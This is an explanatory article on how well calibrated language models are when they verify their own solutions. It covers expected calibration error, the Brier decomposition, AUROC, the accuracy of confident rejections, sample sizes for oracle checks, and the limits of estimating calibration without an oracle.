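# How well calibrated is a model that checks its own work? Calibration error and the accuracy of confident rejections

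## Models that judge their own solutions

A large language model can judge a solution it has written. The model receives the problem and the solution in a new prompt and answers "correct" or "incorrect". Anything that gives such a verdict on a candidate solution is a *verifier*. A verifier can be an ordinary program or a second model, but in many systems it is the same model that wrote the solution, and the system acts on its verdict with no further check.

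### Why a model does its own checking

Developers use self-checking mainly because better checks are scarce. The standard way to train a model to reason, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has the model attempt each problem several times and rewards the attempts whose final answer matches an answer key. This suits problems with a short, known answer but not proofs, where every step needs checking. Even when a final answer matches, the steps leading to it can be wrong.

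People can grade the steps of a solution, but slowly. In *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), mathematically trained annotators graded 200 model-written solutions to olympiad-level problems step by step, which took more than 500 hours, or about two and a half hours per solution. Training produces far more solutions than that. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes fairly small runs of 1,000 training steps, with 128 problems per step and 8 attempts at each problem, which comes to roughly a million solutions. Most of those are easier to grade than an olympiad proof, but there are still too many for people to grade.

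The other reason is a belief that checking is easier than solving, known as the generation-verification gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, point out that the phrase covers several different things. With facts, a model may do better on "Is Paris the capital of France?" than on "What is the capital of France?", because choosing between yes and no is easier than choosing a name from the whole vocabulary. With taste, a reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it. With computation, the idea goes back to the P versus NP problem. Proposed solutions to many puzzles are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that some of these puzzles can't be solved quickly.

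Countdown puzzles are a small example of the computational gap between finding a solution and checking it. The player has to combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) give the numbers 2, 3, 5 and 7 and the target 19, which can be reached with (7 × 3) − 2. Finding this solution takes some trial and error, while checking it takes one multiplication and one subtraction. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) extends the argument to deduction in general, where a solver has to find a whole chain of inferences from premises to conclusion, but a checker only has to test each link of an existing chain.

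It is less clear how far this holds for real models. Davidson and colleagues trained eight open models on invented facts and found that the models could recognise a fact before they could produce it. But when the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models produced the new answer and still accepted the old one as well. Pandit and colleagues had three frontier models from 2025 check their own olympiad solutions, and on most problems a model judged a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. This is a modest result, because a verifier that accepted every step would score exactly the share written correctly. A model exceeds that score whenever it rejects more wrong steps than correct ones.

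Getting better at solving problems does not reliably make a model better at checking solutions. Chen and colleagues trained three small models to solve mathematics problems and then tested them as judges of another model's solutions. The smallest model's accuracy stayed at about 46 percent, the middle one's fell from 60 to 55 percent, and the largest one's rose from 64 to 69 percent.

### What systems do with the verdict

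In *self-critique*, a model reviews its own output and then revises, keeps or discards it. Suppose a model answers the Countdown puzzle with 5 × 3 + 7 − 2 and claims it makes 19. When prompted to check, it recalculates, gets 20, rejects the expression and writes (7 × 3) − 2 instead. *Self-Refine* (2023) made this loop popular. The same model wrote, criticised and rewrote each answer with no extra training, and average performance over seven tasks rose by about 20 percentage points.

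The loop needs a verdict to determine when to stop, though. *Learning from Mistakes via Cooperative Study Assistant for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that Self-Refine's results got worse after two rounds because the model could hardly distinguish correct answers from wrong ones and kept revising the correct ones. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) came to a similar conclusion for reasoning problems without outside feedback. Both findings are about 2023 models, but the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) still sorts refinement loops by whether the feedback comes from the model itself or from outside.

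A model can also use its verdicts to choose among several answers. It attempts the Countdown puzzle many times, judges each attempt separately, and returns the one with the best score. If 5 × 3 + 7 − 2 turns up nine times and (7 × 3) − 2 once, a good verifier still picks the second. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) drew 200 answers per problem from Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model of 2024, on 15 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest. Choosing the most common answer solved 4 of the 15. Choosing by the model's own verdicts, with direct comparisons between candidates when scores were close, solved 8. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

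A model's verdicts have their widest effect when they are used in training. The system turns the verdict on each Countdown attempt into a reward, 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", and adjusts the model to make attempts with above-average reward more likely. Researchers call the model the *policy* in its role as the producer of solutions. A simpler variant uses the verdict as a filter, adding accepted solutions to the next round of training data and discarding rejected ones. Either way, a wrong verdict affects more than the problem it was about, because training strengthens whatever the verifier accepts.

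Some systems also have the model write the problems. In this setup, called *self-play*, one model, or copies of it, sets tasks, solves them and often judges the solutions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) traces the idea to game-playing programs such as AlphaZero. Researchers applied it to language models to avoid the need for human-written data. The rules of a game determine who won, but language models need another way to determine the result, and systems use different methods.

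In *Absolute Zero* (2025), one model proposes and solves tasks, and an environment supplies the feedback. *SPELL* (2025), which reviews such systems, describes the tasks as coding problems and the feedback as the result of running the code. *Self-Questioning Language Models* (2025) separates a proposer, which writes questions on a set topic such as arithmetic, from a solver. According to *SPELL*, the reward for arithmetic questions depends on whether the solver's answers agree with one another. Simonds and colleagues went furthest in removing outside feedback. In their full loop, a 7-billion-parameter model generated integration problems, solved them, and was rewarded solely on the verdicts of a frozen copy of itself.

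### Putting a probability on the verdict

A verdict of "incorrect" doesn't show whether the model is nearly certain or just guessing. Researchers therefore need a numerical confidence score for each verdict, which they get in several ways.

One is to read it from the model's token probabilities. Before a model writes each token (a word or a piece of a word), it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores translate into probabilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, showed a model a question and its own proposed answer, asked whether the answer was (A) True or (B) False, and took the probability of the "True" option as the model's probability that the answer was correct. They called this quantity P(True). Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, spells out a version of the calculation.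 Let $\ell_{\text{True}}$ be the combined score of the tokens that spell "True" (with or without a capital or a leading space), and $\ell_{\text{False}}$ the same for "False". Then

$$P(\text{True}) = \frac{e^{\ell_{\text{True}}}}{e^{\ell_{\text{True}}} + e^{\ell_{\text{False}}}}.$$

P(True) is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and about 0.12 when "False" leads by 2 points. The formula ignores every other token, so it gives a value for P(True) even when the model's most likely next word is "maybe".

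A model can also state its confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asks for an answer to a four-choice question together with a probability from 0 to 100, where 25 means a pure guess. It counts a refusal as a random answer at 25 percent, because leaving refusals out would inflate the scores of models that refuse mostly on hard questions. On questions about chemistry and materials, *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) found that stated confidence averaged 0.91 when given with the answer and 0.87 when given afterwards. The higher confidence was not better calibrated, meaning it did not match accuracy more closely.

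The remaining method is to ask for the verdict many times and count how often the verifier accepts the solution. Zhao and colleagues collected 50 verdicts on each solution, so a solution that passed 49 of them scored 0.98. This works with any model that can answer "correct" or "incorrect", even when its developer hides the token probabilities. But it takes 50 extra queries per solution, and it measures how consistent the verifier is, so a wrong solution that the verifier accepts every time scores 1.

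These numbers are easy to confuse with the model's confidence in an answer as it produces it, which can be measured by how probable the answer was or how often the model repeats it. On one AIME problem from Zhao and colleagues, 124 of 200 attempts ended in the wrong answer, 1, and a single attempt ended in the right answer, 601. Measured by agreement among answers, the model was 62 percent confident in 1 and half a percent confident in 601. But when it checked its solutions, it gave those ending in 1 scores of at most 0.36 and the one ending in 601 a score of 0.98. Zhao and colleagues chose this problem as an illustration. In the same table, a wrong answer that appeared 11 times scored 0.76, so the scores ranked the candidates well but were not very reliable as probabilities.

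Whether the self-check or the answer's probability is the better guide depends on the model and the questions. Phalod compared them on multiple-choice tests with five small open models, measuring the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer outscores a randomly chosen wrong one (0.5 means the score is useless for telling them apart). For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on ARC-Challenge, a science test, the average log-probability of the answer's tokens reached 0.555 and the self-check reached 0.886. For the small TinyLlama model on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, the average log-probability reached 0.562, but the self-check reached only 0.363, which is worse than chance. A cruder measure of answer probability, with no adjustment for the answer's length, often did as well as the self-check or better, without extra computation.

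Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to estimate P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer to a question, before any answer is proposed. P(IK) is a forecast about the model's own attempts, so it cannot serve as a verdict on a particular solution.

The word "confidence" is also ambiguous because it can refer to the solution or to the verdict. A verifier that gives a solution a 0.05 probability of being correct has little confidence in the solution but 0.95 confidence in the verdict "incorrect". A *confident rejection* is one where the verifier's probability that the solution is correct is at or below a threshold fixed in advance, such as 0.1.

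### Comparing verdicts with the truth

Finding out whether a verdict was right requires an *oracle*, a check that does not depend on the verifier, such as an answer key, a test suite, a proof checker or a panel of expert graders. For Countdown, a few lines of code can evaluate the expression and confirm that it uses only the given numbers. Gupta and Joshi (2026) write in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of errors in automatic checking, that "a verifier is not an oracle". Oracles can also be wrong. A program that compares answers as strings of characters may mark 0.5 wrong because the key has 1/2. Measuring a verifier's accuracy still requires treating some check as the standard of truth.

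The verifier's verdict is either *acceptance* ("correct") or *rejection* ("incorrect"), and the oracle finds the solution either correct or wrong, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Oracle: solution is correct | Oracle: solution is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Verifier accepts** | correct acceptance | false acceptance |
| **Verifier rejects** | false rejection | correct rejection |

The verifier makes a false acceptance if it passes 5 × 3 + 7 − 2 as a way to make 19, since the expression equals 20. If it rejects (7 × 3) − 2 because the 5 is left over, that is a false rejection, since the puzzle does not require every number.

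Four rates follow from the table. Each has a more common technical name, which assumes that "correct" is the positive verdict.

| Rate | What it measures | Common name |
|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts | false positive rate |
| False rejection rate | share of correct solutions that the verifier rejects | false negative rate |
| Rejection recall | share of wrong solutions that the verifier rejects | true negative rate |
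| Rejection accuracy | share of rejected solutions that the oracle also finds wrong | negative predictive value |

The common metric names can mislead because papers disagree about which verdict is the positive one. Pandit and colleagues count a correct step as positive, so their true negative rate is rejection recall. Gupta and Joshi use the same convention, so the average recall of 0.86 to 0.93 they report for rule-based checkers of mathematics answers is the share of correct answers that the checkers accept. When Zhao and colleagues write that language models have low recall, they mean that the models overlook mistakes. A recall of 0.9 could therefore describe a verifier that accepts nearly all good solutions or one that catches nearly all bad ones.

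How far we can trust a model that checks its own work depends on two things. The first is whether its confidence matches its accuracy. If it is well calibrated, the oracle should find that about 80 percent of the solutions it gives a probability of 0.8 are correct. The second is whether its confident rejections are reliable. When the model confidently rejects a correct solution, self-critique abandons that solution, selection passes over it, and training steers the model away from it.

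Good calibration does not guarantee accurate confident rejections, or vice versa. If exactly half of a set of solutions are correct, a verifier that gives each one a 0.5 probability of being correct is perfectly calibrated but never makes a confident rejection. Another verifier might accept far too many solutions, with far too much confidence, and still be right nearly every time it confidently rejects one.

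## Calculating calibration error and rejection accuracy

Calibration can only be measured over many solutions. If a verifier gives one solution a 0.8 probability of being correct and the oracle marks it wrong, this is little evidence of poor calibration, because a well-calibrated verifier should see a fifth of such solutions turn out wrong. For each solution, the calculation uses the verifier's probability that it is correct and the oracle's label, which is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one.

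### Expected calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use what has become the standard method. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into equal bins, sort the predictions into them by confidence, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Applied to a verifier, with $n$ solutions and $M$ bins, where bin $B_m$ holds $|B_m|$ solutions, the *expected calibration error* (ECE) is

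$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $\text{conf}(B_m)$ is the average probability that the verifier gave to the solutions in the bin, and $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of them that the oracle finds correct. An invented verifier that has judged 200 solutions might produce these figures:

| Probability of being correct | Solutions | Average probability | Share correct | Signed gap |
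|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 20 | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | +0.10 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 100 | 0.95 | 0.75 | +0.20 |

The top bin holds half the solutions and has a gap of 0.20, so it adds 0.10 to the ECE. The other bins together add 0.04, so the ECE is 0.14.

A *reliability diagram* plots the same table, with the average probability on the horizontal axis and the share correct on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated verifier's points would lie on the diagonal, but this verifier's start above it and end well below it. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent a few solutions or thousands.

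The signed gap in the last column is the average probability minus the share correct. It is positive when the verifier overrates the solutions in a bin and negative when it underrates them. ECE drops this sign, but it matters for a verifier, because a negative gap in the lowest bin means that the verifier is too sure of its rejections. This verifier is thus overconfident both when it accepts and when it rejects. Averaged over all 200 solutions, the signed gap is 0.10 (an average probability of 0.705 against 0.605 correct), which is less than the ECE because the negative gaps offset part of the positive ones.

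Papers also differ in which confidence they use to calculate ECE. Guo and colleagues use the probability of the predicted class, which for a verifier is its confidence in the verdict. A rejection at 0.05 and an acceptance at 0.95 then fall in the same bin, because the verifier is 95 percent sure of each. Suppose it makes 100 of each, and all of the acceptances but only 90 of the rejections are right. Together they are right 95 percent of the time, so the ECE is zero. If the ECE is calculated from the probability that the solution is correct, the two groups fall in separate bins. The ECE is then 0.05, and the diagram shows that the rejections are less reliable than the verifier's confidence implies. Only this second calculation is useful for judging rejections.

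### The Brier score

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the probability $p_i$ and the oracle's finding $y_i$, and it needs no bins:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. Answering 0.5 every time scores 0.25. The score rewards calibration, but it also rewards telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate the two. Group the solutions by the probability they received, so that $n_k$ of them have probability $p_k$ and a share $o_k$ of those are correct, and let $\bar{y}$ be the share correct overall. Then

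$$\text{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - o_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(o_k - \bar{y})^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})}_{\text{uncertainty}}.$$

Reliability measures calibration error using squared gaps so, despite its name, lower is better. Resolution measures how much the share of correct solutions varies between groups. Uncertainty depends only on the mix of correct and wrong solutions, so the verifier cannot affect it.

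If we assign every solution in the table above its bin's average probability, reliability is 0.024, resolution is 0.032 and uncertainty is 0.239, which gives a Brier score of 0.231. A verifier that gave every solution the same probability, 0.605, would score 0.239, which is only 0.008 worse. The difference is small because the verifier's calibration error cancels most of what it gains from separating correct solutions from incorrect ones. Correcting the probabilities without changing the bins would lower the score to 0.207.

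Resolution does not depend on which groups have the higher share correct. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a classifier that always predicts the opposite of the truth. The classifier's resolution is as high as possible even though every prediction is wrong. Only the reliability term reflects the errors, reaching its maximum of 1.

### What bins and small samples do to the result

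ECE depends on how the analyst draws the bins. Wide bins hide errors because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel. In *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) proved that, with unlimited data, binning can lower the measured calibration error but not raise it. They also proved that any set of bins can give an error of zero when the true error is at least 0.49, out of a maximum of 1. For an image classifier they had already recalibrated, 15 bins gave an error of about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

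Small samples, by contrast, inflate expected calibration error (ECE). Suppose a perfectly calibrated verifier gives each of 20 solutions a 0.8 probability of being correct. On average 16 will be correct, but 14 or 18 would not be surprising. ECE counts a gap in either direction as error, so chance gaps don't cancel out. With 20 solutions, the average gap between the stated probability and the fraction correct is about 0.07, although the true error is zero. With 2,000 solutions, it would be about 0.007.

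In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated a perfectly calibrated model a million times, with 200 examples and 15 equal-width bins each time, and the ECE was consistently large. They found that the best number of bins grows with the sample size, and that bins with equal numbers of examples give a less biased estimate than bins of equal width. The bias also affected the choice between three recalibration methods for ten image classifiers. The method with the lowest standard ECE also had the lowest true error, by their best estimate, for only three of the ten. With their alternative measure, which keeps adding equal-count bins as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next, this was true for seven.

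Equal-count bins can understate the calibration gap for confident rejections. If a verifier confidently rejects 6 percent of solutions and the analyst uses ten equal-count bins, the lowest bin mixes those rejections with solutions the verifier was less sure about. Putting a bin boundary at the rejection threshold avoids this.

The method in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) sets the bins from the data. It sorts the predictions by probability and merges neighbouring groups until the share correct never falls as the probability rises. Two analysts with the same data therefore get the same diagram. The method also splits the Brier score into parts for calibration and discrimination. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) notes that unstable bins can also distort the reliability term of the ordinary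 Brier decomposition, although less so in large datasets.

### Calibration without discrimination

A verifier that always outputs 0.5 can be perfectly calibrated, but it can't distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones. The usual measure of that ability is the *AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of correct solutions accepted against the share of wrong solutions accepted as the acceptance threshold falls from 1 to 0. The area under it is the chance that a correct solution outscores a wrong one, with ties counting half. Phalod used this measure to compare self-checks with answer probabilities. The verifier in the table above scores about 0.69 if solutions in the same bin count as ties.

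A verifier can also rank solutions perfectly with badly calibrated probabilities. Suppose half of all solutions are correct, and the verifier assigns a probability of 0.58 to each correct solution and 0.52 to each wrong one. Its AUROC is 1. With twenty equal bins, its ECE is 0.47, since the solutions at 0.52 are never correct and those at 0.58 always are. With ten bins, both groups fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, and the ECE drops to 0.05.

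Poor calibration is easier to fix than a failure to distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones. Anyone with some oracle findings can replace 0.52 with a value near 0 and 0.58 with a value near 1 without changing the ranking. If a verifier gives every solution the same probability, no such adjustment can separate the correct solutions from the incorrect ones.

There is some evidence that models better at telling solutions apart are worse calibrated. *Can LLMs Reliably Evaluate Themselves?* found this pattern consistently across eleven models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, each of which chose between two of its own solutions and stated its confidence. But the paper used a group of larger models as the standard of truth, and these can make the same mistakes as the smaller models, so the pattern still needs to be confirmed with answer keys.

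AUROC gives little information about confident rejections because it averages over all pairs of solutions. If 30 of 700 correct solutions are ranked at the very bottom, AUROC falls by at most about 0.04, but those 30 could be half of the verifier's confident rejections.

### The accuracy of confident rejections

Given a threshold $t$ fixed in advance, the accuracy of confident rejections is the share of solutions with a probability of $t$ or less that the oracle finds wrong:

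$$A(t) = \frac{\text{number of solutions with } p_i \le t \text{ and } y_i = 0}{\text{number of solutions with } p_i \le t}.$$

Calibration puts a floor under this number. Suppose that the verifier is calibrated at every probability from 0 to $t$, so that a share $p$ of the solutions with probability $p$ are correct. Then the share of correct solutions among all those it confidently rejects equals their average probability. None of them has a probability above $t$, so the average can't exceed $t$ either. At most a share $t$ of the confident rejections are therefore mistaken, and

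$$A(t) \ge 1 - t.$$

With a threshold of 0.1, at least 90 percent of the rejections should be right, and usually more are. If 40 rejected solutions have a probability of 0.02 and 10 have a probability of 0.10, the expected number of correct solutions among the 50 rejected is 0.8 + 1 = 1.8, for a rejection accuracy of 96.4 percent. These are long-run figures, so accuracy in a small sample can fall below 90 percent by chance.

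The derivation requires only that the average probability below the threshold match the share correct over that whole range. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that ECE is impossible to estimate from data in many practical cases. Their alternative, Cutoff Calibration Error, suits the derivation because it checks calibration over intervals of probability, including the range from 0 to $t$.

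A low ECE over the whole range, by contrast, does not guarantee that floor. Imagine 1,000 solutions, 60 of which get a probability of 0.05. Half of those 60 are correct. The verifier is perfectly calibrated on the other 940, all of which get probabilities above the threshold. The 60 solutions have a gap of 0.45 and make up 6 percent of the total, so

$$\text{ECE} = 0.06 \times 0.45 = 0.027.$$

That is a good score by current standards. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, *Calibration without Ground Truth* (2026) reports ECEs of 0.049 for Qwen3-8B and 0.037 for LLaMA-3.1-8B after recalibration against the answer key. But this verifier's confident rejections, which should be right 95 percent of the time, are right only half the time.

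The same arithmetic shows when a low ECE does offer some protection. Let $w$ be the share of all solutions that the verifier confidently rejects. A gap among them adds $w$ times its size to the ECE, so the gap can't be larger than $\text{ECE}/w$ (as long as no bin straddles the threshold). Therefore

$$A(t) \ge 1 - t - \frac{\text{ECE}}{w}.$$

For the verifier above, with $t = 0.05$ and $w = 0.06$, this guarantees a rejection accuracy of only 50 percent, which is its actual accuracy. If it confidently rejected half of all solutions with the same ECE, the guarantee would be almost 90 percent. ECE gives the weakest guarantee about rejections for verifiers that rarely reject with confidence. Guo and colleagues also describe the *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any bin, which would be 0.45 here and would reveal the problem. But this measure gives small bins too much weight, since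 the largest gap often comes from a bin with only a handful of solutions.

### Why the share of wrong solutions matters

Rejection accuracy also depends on how many solutions were wrong to begin with. Let $\pi$ be the share of wrong solutions, $r$ the rejection recall and $f$ the false rejection rate. Of all solutions, a share $r\pi$ are wrong and rejected, and a share $f(1-\pi)$ are correct and rejected. So

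$$\text{rejection accuracy} = \frac{r\pi}{r\pi + f(1-\pi)}.$$

The table below applies this to a verifier that rejects half of all wrong solutions and 5 percent of correct ones.

| Share wrong | Wrong solutions rejected, per 1,000 | Correct solutions rejected, per 1,000 | Rejection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 400 | 10 | 98% |
| 50% | 250 | 25 | 91% |
| 20% | 100 | 40 | 71% |
| 10% | 50 | 45 | 53% |

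The verifier's recall and false rejection rate are the same in every row. Its rejection accuracy falls from 98 to 53 percent only because there are fewer wrong solutions to find and more correct ones to reject by mistake. Doctors face the same problem when they screen healthy people with a test that works well on sick patients.

This matters for any system that trains on its own verdicts. If training works, the policy makes fewer mistakes, which makes a fixed verifier's rejections less trustworthy. When only a tenth of solutions are wrong, keeping rejection accuracy at 95 percent with the same recall would require cutting the false rejection rate from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent. Real verifiers may do worse than the table suggests, because a better policy's remaining mistakes are probably harder to spot, which would lower recall too.

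The share of wrong solutions also affects calibration. When 80 percent of solutions are wrong, about 2 percent of the rejected ones are correct, so giving them a 0.02 probability of being correct is about right. When 10 percent are wrong, 47 percent of the rejected solutions are correct, and 0.02 is far too low. A verifier that gives the same probabilities to the same kinds of solution can't be calibrated in both situations.

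Rejection accuracy is therefore hard to interpret on its own. A verifier that rejects everything has a rejection accuracy equal to the share wrong, so a score of 90 percent shows no skill on a set where 90 percent of solutions are wrong. A verifier that rejects one absurd solution in a thousand and accepts the rest scores 100 percent. Readers can detect the first problem if the share wrong is reported, and the second if recall is. They also need both numbers to compare verifiers from different papers, because they can then calculate each verifier's false rejection rate and what its rejection accuracy would be at the same share of wrong solutions. A later section on olympiad mathematics covers a real case where rejections were accurate but rare.

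The corresponding metric for acceptances is the *precision of confident acceptances*, the share of confidently accepted solutions that the oracle finds correct. As a policy improves, its verifier's acceptances become more reliable and its rejections less reliable. For the verifier in the table, the precision of all acceptances, confident or not, rises from 32 percent when 80 percent of solutions are wrong to 94 percent when 10 percent are wrong.

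Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, measured the precision of acceptances on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended its answers against challenges from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. An answer counted as high-confidence if the smaller model accepted it and the larger one had never changed it. These answers made up 77 percent of the total, and 84.2 percent of them were correct. Accuracy on the remaining answers was about 30 points lower, or roughly 54 percent, so discarding them all would have removed more correct answers than wrong ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, the difference in accuracy between accepted and rejected answers sometimes vanished or reversed for weaker pairs of models.

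### How many rejections the oracle has to check

Confident rejections are often rare, so estimates of their accuracy tend to rest on small numbers. Suppose the oracle checks 60 and confirms 57, or 95 percent. The textbook interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 89.5 to 100.5 percent, which is impossible at the upper end. The *Wilson interval* avoids this. For $k$ confirmed rejections out of $n$, with $\hat{a} = k/n$ and $z = 1.96$ for 95 percent confidence, its limits are

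$$\frac{\hat{a} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{a}(1-\hat{a})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}.$$

If 57 out of 60 confident rejections are correct, the 95 percent confidence interval for their accuracy runs from 86 to 98 percent. A verifier with that record might meet an accuracy target of 95 percent, or it might make nearly three times as many mistakes as the target allows.

When the oracle finds no mistakes, the calculation is simpler. If the true error rate among confident rejections is $e$, the chance of seeing no mistakes in $n$ independent checks is $(1-e)^n$. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for $e$ gives roughly $3/n$, known as the *rule of three*. After 60 checks without a mistake, the error rate could still be 5 percent. A claim of 99 percent accuracy needs about 300 checks with no mistakes, or about 475 with one. The rule of three gives only an upper limit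 on the error rate. The Wilson interval is two-sided and slightly stricter here, giving a lower limit of 98.7 percent accuracy after 300 checks without a mistake.

Both calculations assume that the checks are independent. Checks of eight attempts at one problem are not independent, because a verifier that misinterprets the problem may wrongly reject every correct attempt. Three hundred rejections from 40 problems are therefore weaker evidence than 300 from 300 problems. Analysts also have to fix the threshold before anyone looks at the oracle's findings, because trying ten thresholds and reporting the best rejection accuracy will usually give a figure that is too high.

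Finding 300 confident rejections by random sampling takes many hours of checking. If the verifier confidently rejects 6 percent of solutions, the oracle has to check about 5,000 solutions to find 300 confident rejections. Pandit and colleagues' annotators needed two and a half hours per solution for olympiad problems. At that rate, checking 5,000 solutions would take 12,500 hours, compared with 750 hours for the 300 rejections alone.

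The cheaper approach is to sample by confidence band. The verifier's probabilities cost little to collect, so the analyst can record them for every solution, divide the solutions into bands, and send a set number from each band to the oracle. In this invented example, the oracle checks 600 of 10,000 solutions:

| Probability of being correct | Solutions | Checked | Found wrong | Solutions represented by each check |
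|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.1 | 600 | 200 | 180 | 3 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 3,400 | 200 | 80 | 17 |
| 0.9 to 1 | 6,000 | 200 | 10 | 30 |

A random sample of 600 would have included only about 36 confident rejections. This sample has 200, of which 180 are correct, which directly gives an accuracy of 90 percent. The usual Wilson interval applies.

Any figure that combines bands needs *reweighting*, because confident rejections make up a much larger share of the sample than of the full set. Each checked solution has to count for the number of solutions it represents. The oracle found 270 of the 600 checked solutions wrong, or 45 percent, but the weighted estimate is 180 × 3 + 80 × 17 + 10 × 30 = 2,200 wrong solutions, or 22 percent of the full 10,000. Recall changes even more. Confident rejections catch 67 percent of the wrong solutions in the sample (180 of 270), but only about 25 percent of the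 estimated total (540 of 2,200). ECE needs the same weights. The Wilson formula does not cover weighted totals, so the usual way to get an interval for them is to redraw the checked solutions at random within each band, thousands of times, and see how much the result varies.

### Estimating calibration without an oracle

All of these calculations need oracle findings. Wang (2026) claims in *The Verification Tax*, a single-author preprint from April, that nothing can substitute for them, and that even with them calibration is harder to measure than most evaluations assume.

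The result for measurements with an oracle builds on the trade-off between wide and narrow bins. Let $\varepsilon$ be the model's error rate, $m$ the number of checked answers, and $L$ a limit on how fast the calibration gap can change with confidence. (With $L = 1$, the gaps at 0.8 and 0.9 can differ by at most 0.1.) With $B$ bins, the error from cancelling inside bins is at most $L/B$, and the error from chance is about $\sqrt{\varepsilon B/m}$. Choosing $B$ to make the two equal gives a total error of about

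$$\left(\frac{L\varepsilon}{m}\right)^{1/3}.$$

Wang argues that no method using randomly chosen checks can do much better in the worst case. For Llama-3.1-405B on the 14,042 questions of MMLU, the formula gives about 0.025, compared with 0.006 for plain accuracy. The verifier that was wrong in half of its confident rejections had an ECE of 0.027, which would be barely distinguishable from noise.

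The proof of the cube-root result assumes that the gap changes smoothly and that the model's confidence clusters near its actual accuracy. The theorem also omits constant factors, and its lower bound has an extra logarithmic factor, so 0.025 is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Wang nevertheless uses such figures as cut-offs to decide which published improvements are real.

Choosing which answers to check can make the estimate of ECE more accurate. ECE ignores the sign of each gap between confidence and accuracy, so chance errors inflate it. A first round of checks can establish the sign at each confidence level, and a second can then measure the size of the gap with errors that average out. Wang shows that the estimation error falls to about $\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$. On MMLU, 2,000 checks chosen this way gave errors below 0.01 for three models. Sampling by confidence band also selects which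 answers to check, but Wang's method adjusts the selection as results come in.

For a model that checks itself, the more relevant theorem covers estimates that use no oracle findings, including those based on self-checks, agreement among repeated answers, or a second model acting as judge. Wang's proof compares a world where the model is perfectly calibrated with one where its accuracy differs from its confidence by a fixed amount everywhere. The questions, answers, confidences and self-checks are identical in both worlds, which differ only in which answers are correct. An estimate that doesn't use this information is therefore the same in both worlds, so it is off by at least half that amount in at least one of them. Wang puts this worst-case error at 1/2 or more whenever $L$ is at least 1.

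The figure of 1/2 does not follow from the proof as written, which requires a world where accuracy exceeds confidence by 1. This is possible only where confidence is 0. We can repair the argument by comparing the calibrated world with one where every answer is wrong or one where every answer is right. If the average confidence is $c$, the ECE is $c$ when every answer is wrong and $1-c$ when every answer is right. One of these is at least 1/2, so the worst-case error is at least 1/4. Wang measured an average confidence of 0.96 for Llama-3.1-405B on MMLU, which makes the worst-case error at least 0.48.

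The repaired argument does give a worst-case error of at least 1/2 for rejection accuracy. The solutions that a verifier confidently rejects could all be wrong or all be correct, and we can't tell these cases apart without an oracle. Rejection accuracy is 100 percent in the first case and zero in the second, so any estimate is off by at least 50 percentage points in one of them.

If a model marks its answers against its own predictions, every answer counts as correct. Its accuracy is then 100 percent and its ECE is 1 minus its average confidence, which is close to zero only if the model is nearly certain of all its answers. One of Wang's corollaries mistakenly states that the ECE in this case is always zero.

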